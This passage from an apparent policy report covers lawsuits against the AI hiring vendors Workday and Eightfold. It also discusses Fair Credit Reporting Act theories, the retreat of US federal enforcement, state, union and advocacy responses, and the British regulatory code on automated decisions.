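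On 22 June Lin refused to dismiss claims under California's discrimination law, even though some of the plaintiffs live outside California. They allege that Workday designs, trains and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that a company acting for an employer in California is directly liable for its own part in discrimination. The plaintiffs don't first have to show that Workday's customers are liable, which weakens Workday's argument that only the customers make decisions.

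Lin also allowed a claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer. Hughes alleges that software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave and screen people out because of it. If so, removing health information from an application wouldn't protect her, because the gap in her work history would remain. Lin rejected two late additions to the case: a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools in its own hiring.

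The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says the classes would "sweep in millions of applicants" at hundreds of employers, and that it "made none of the decisions they challenge". It adds that two companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data and left customers to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the collective.

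These arguments are stronger now than in 2025, because Lin will look at the evidence instead of mainly at the allegations. If the three features work differently, one set of statistics may not describe them all, though Lin could still divide the applicants into smaller groups. Another risk to the plaintiffs' case is their lawyers. In January, Lin said the evidence suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

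A hearing on the collective action is set for 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). If Workday wins, the 15,000 claimants would have to pursue their age claims separately, and the costs that deter Maya would deter most of them.

### The Eightfold case

In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, applicants are suing a company whose software gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for how likely an applicant is to suit a job. They argue that the score is a consumer report, like a credit report or a background check, a claim that doesn't require them to prove discrimination. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes their claim that Eightfold compiles profiles of applicants, partly from social media, without telling them or giving them a way to object.

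The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers companies that, for a fee, regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports on them to others, including employers. An employer must tell an applicant that it may obtain such a report and get the applicant's written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy. The applicant can then dispute mistakes, and the reporting company normally has 30 days to investigate.

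These rights would go further than the notices that most state AI laws require. An applicant whose degree was missing from the record could see the error and have it corrected. A low score based on accurate facts would be harder to dispute, because the law mainly covers whether information is accurate and complete, not whether it was weighed sensibly.

The law also makes small claims worth bringing. Each person can receive $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation without proving a financial loss, so ten thousand applicants could together claim $1 million to $10 million. They would not have to show that they should have got the job.

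Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates share or its customers supply. If so, it looks less like a credit agency and more like the supplier of a tool that employers use on their own files. But the Act covers evaluating information as well as collecting it, so the plaintiffs could still argue that producing the score is enough for the Act to apply. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said the Act could cover algorithmic scores of workers, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025. The court had not ruled on the theory when Mills described the case in October.

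### Washington retreats and the states reply

Both cases are private lawsuits, and applicants can expect little federal help with claims like Mobley's. The EEOC supported him with a brief in 2024, when Charlotte Burrows chaired it. But it had never sued over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). That report evidently doesn't count the iTutorGroup case as one about AI. In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against adverse impact. The Justice Department went further in its June 2026 opinion, attacking the EEOC's guidelines.

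Applicants can still sue, but they lose an investigator that could demand an employer's records at no cost to them. This loss matters most for AI screening, where the evidence is on the employer's or the vendor's computers. It matters less for intentional discrimination, which the administration still treats as unlawful.

On 17 September the attorneys general of 14 states issued joint guidance stating that adverse impact remains unlawful under federal law and their own, according to Mills. State officials can bring cases that the federal government won't, though only for people their laws protect. Since 1 October, Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Mills also reports that New York City has begun to fine employers under its hiring-software law after years of weak enforcement.

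### What unions ask for

Unions have pressed for rules on AI at work for several years. In April 2024 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, published a draft AI bill that covered job seekers as well as workers. It would have given people the right to get a personal explanation of high-risk decisions and have a human reconsider them. Employers would have had to assess the risks of the AI systems used for such decisions and consult their workers. The TUC's bill had no legal force, and the following year Parliament loosened the rules on automated decisions. The AFL-CIO, the main American federation, launched an AI agenda centred on collective bargaining in October 2025.

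The nearest thing to a union victory, California's "No Robo Bosses Act", would not help job applicants. It would stop employers from relying only on software to fire or discipline workers. Employers would have to verify such a decision with other evidence and tell the worker how to reach a human reviewer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version, sponsored by the state's union federation, in 2025. The legislature passed the new bill at the end of August 2026, and Mills listed it on 1 October as awaiting his signature. The bill covers only people who already have jobs, as do Connecticut's new duty to disclose whether AI contributed to mass layoffs and the Spanish decree on workplace algorithms.

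Unions have good reasons for these priorities. Most of their members have jobs, and unions get their power from bargaining with an employer and, if necessary, striking. Maya can't strike at a firm that never hired her. The 380 people it rejected don't know each other's names, and most will have moved on to other vacancies within weeks.

Outside applicants may still benefit indirectly from union bargaining. Staff who apply for promotion can face the same software, so a union could bargain for human review of internal applications and ask the employer to extend it to all applicants. But members may care more about getting vacancies filled from within, which would leave fewer jobs for outsiders.

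### Campaigns for people without a workplace

Groups organised around something other than a job may represent applicants better. AARP, for example, can speak for older Americans whether or not they have work. In February its charitable arm urged Judge Lin to reject Workday's argument that older applicants can't sue over adverse impact, according to Law360.

Privacy International could test Manatal and Talenteria with vacancies of its own, which no ordinary applicant could do, but it couldn't make either company fix anything.

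Maria Rocha, who started a petition to regulate AI in hiring software, used it in January to pass on the court's notice to potential members of the Workday collective (Rocha (2026), in *Workday Collective Action Lawsuit*). This was useful because an opt-in case can only help people who hear about it in time.

### The British government after Burnham's remarks

Burnham's complaint about the sifting of applications does not appear to have led to a new policy on AI screening. The main measure under way, the statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, was required before he became prime minister.

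The code could matter more to British applicants than a lawsuit like Mobley's, because a regulator can demand an employer's records without waiting for a rejected applicant to prove anything. Sixteen employers agreed to act on the ICO's recommendations without any of their applicants having to find a lawyer or work out which software had rejected them.
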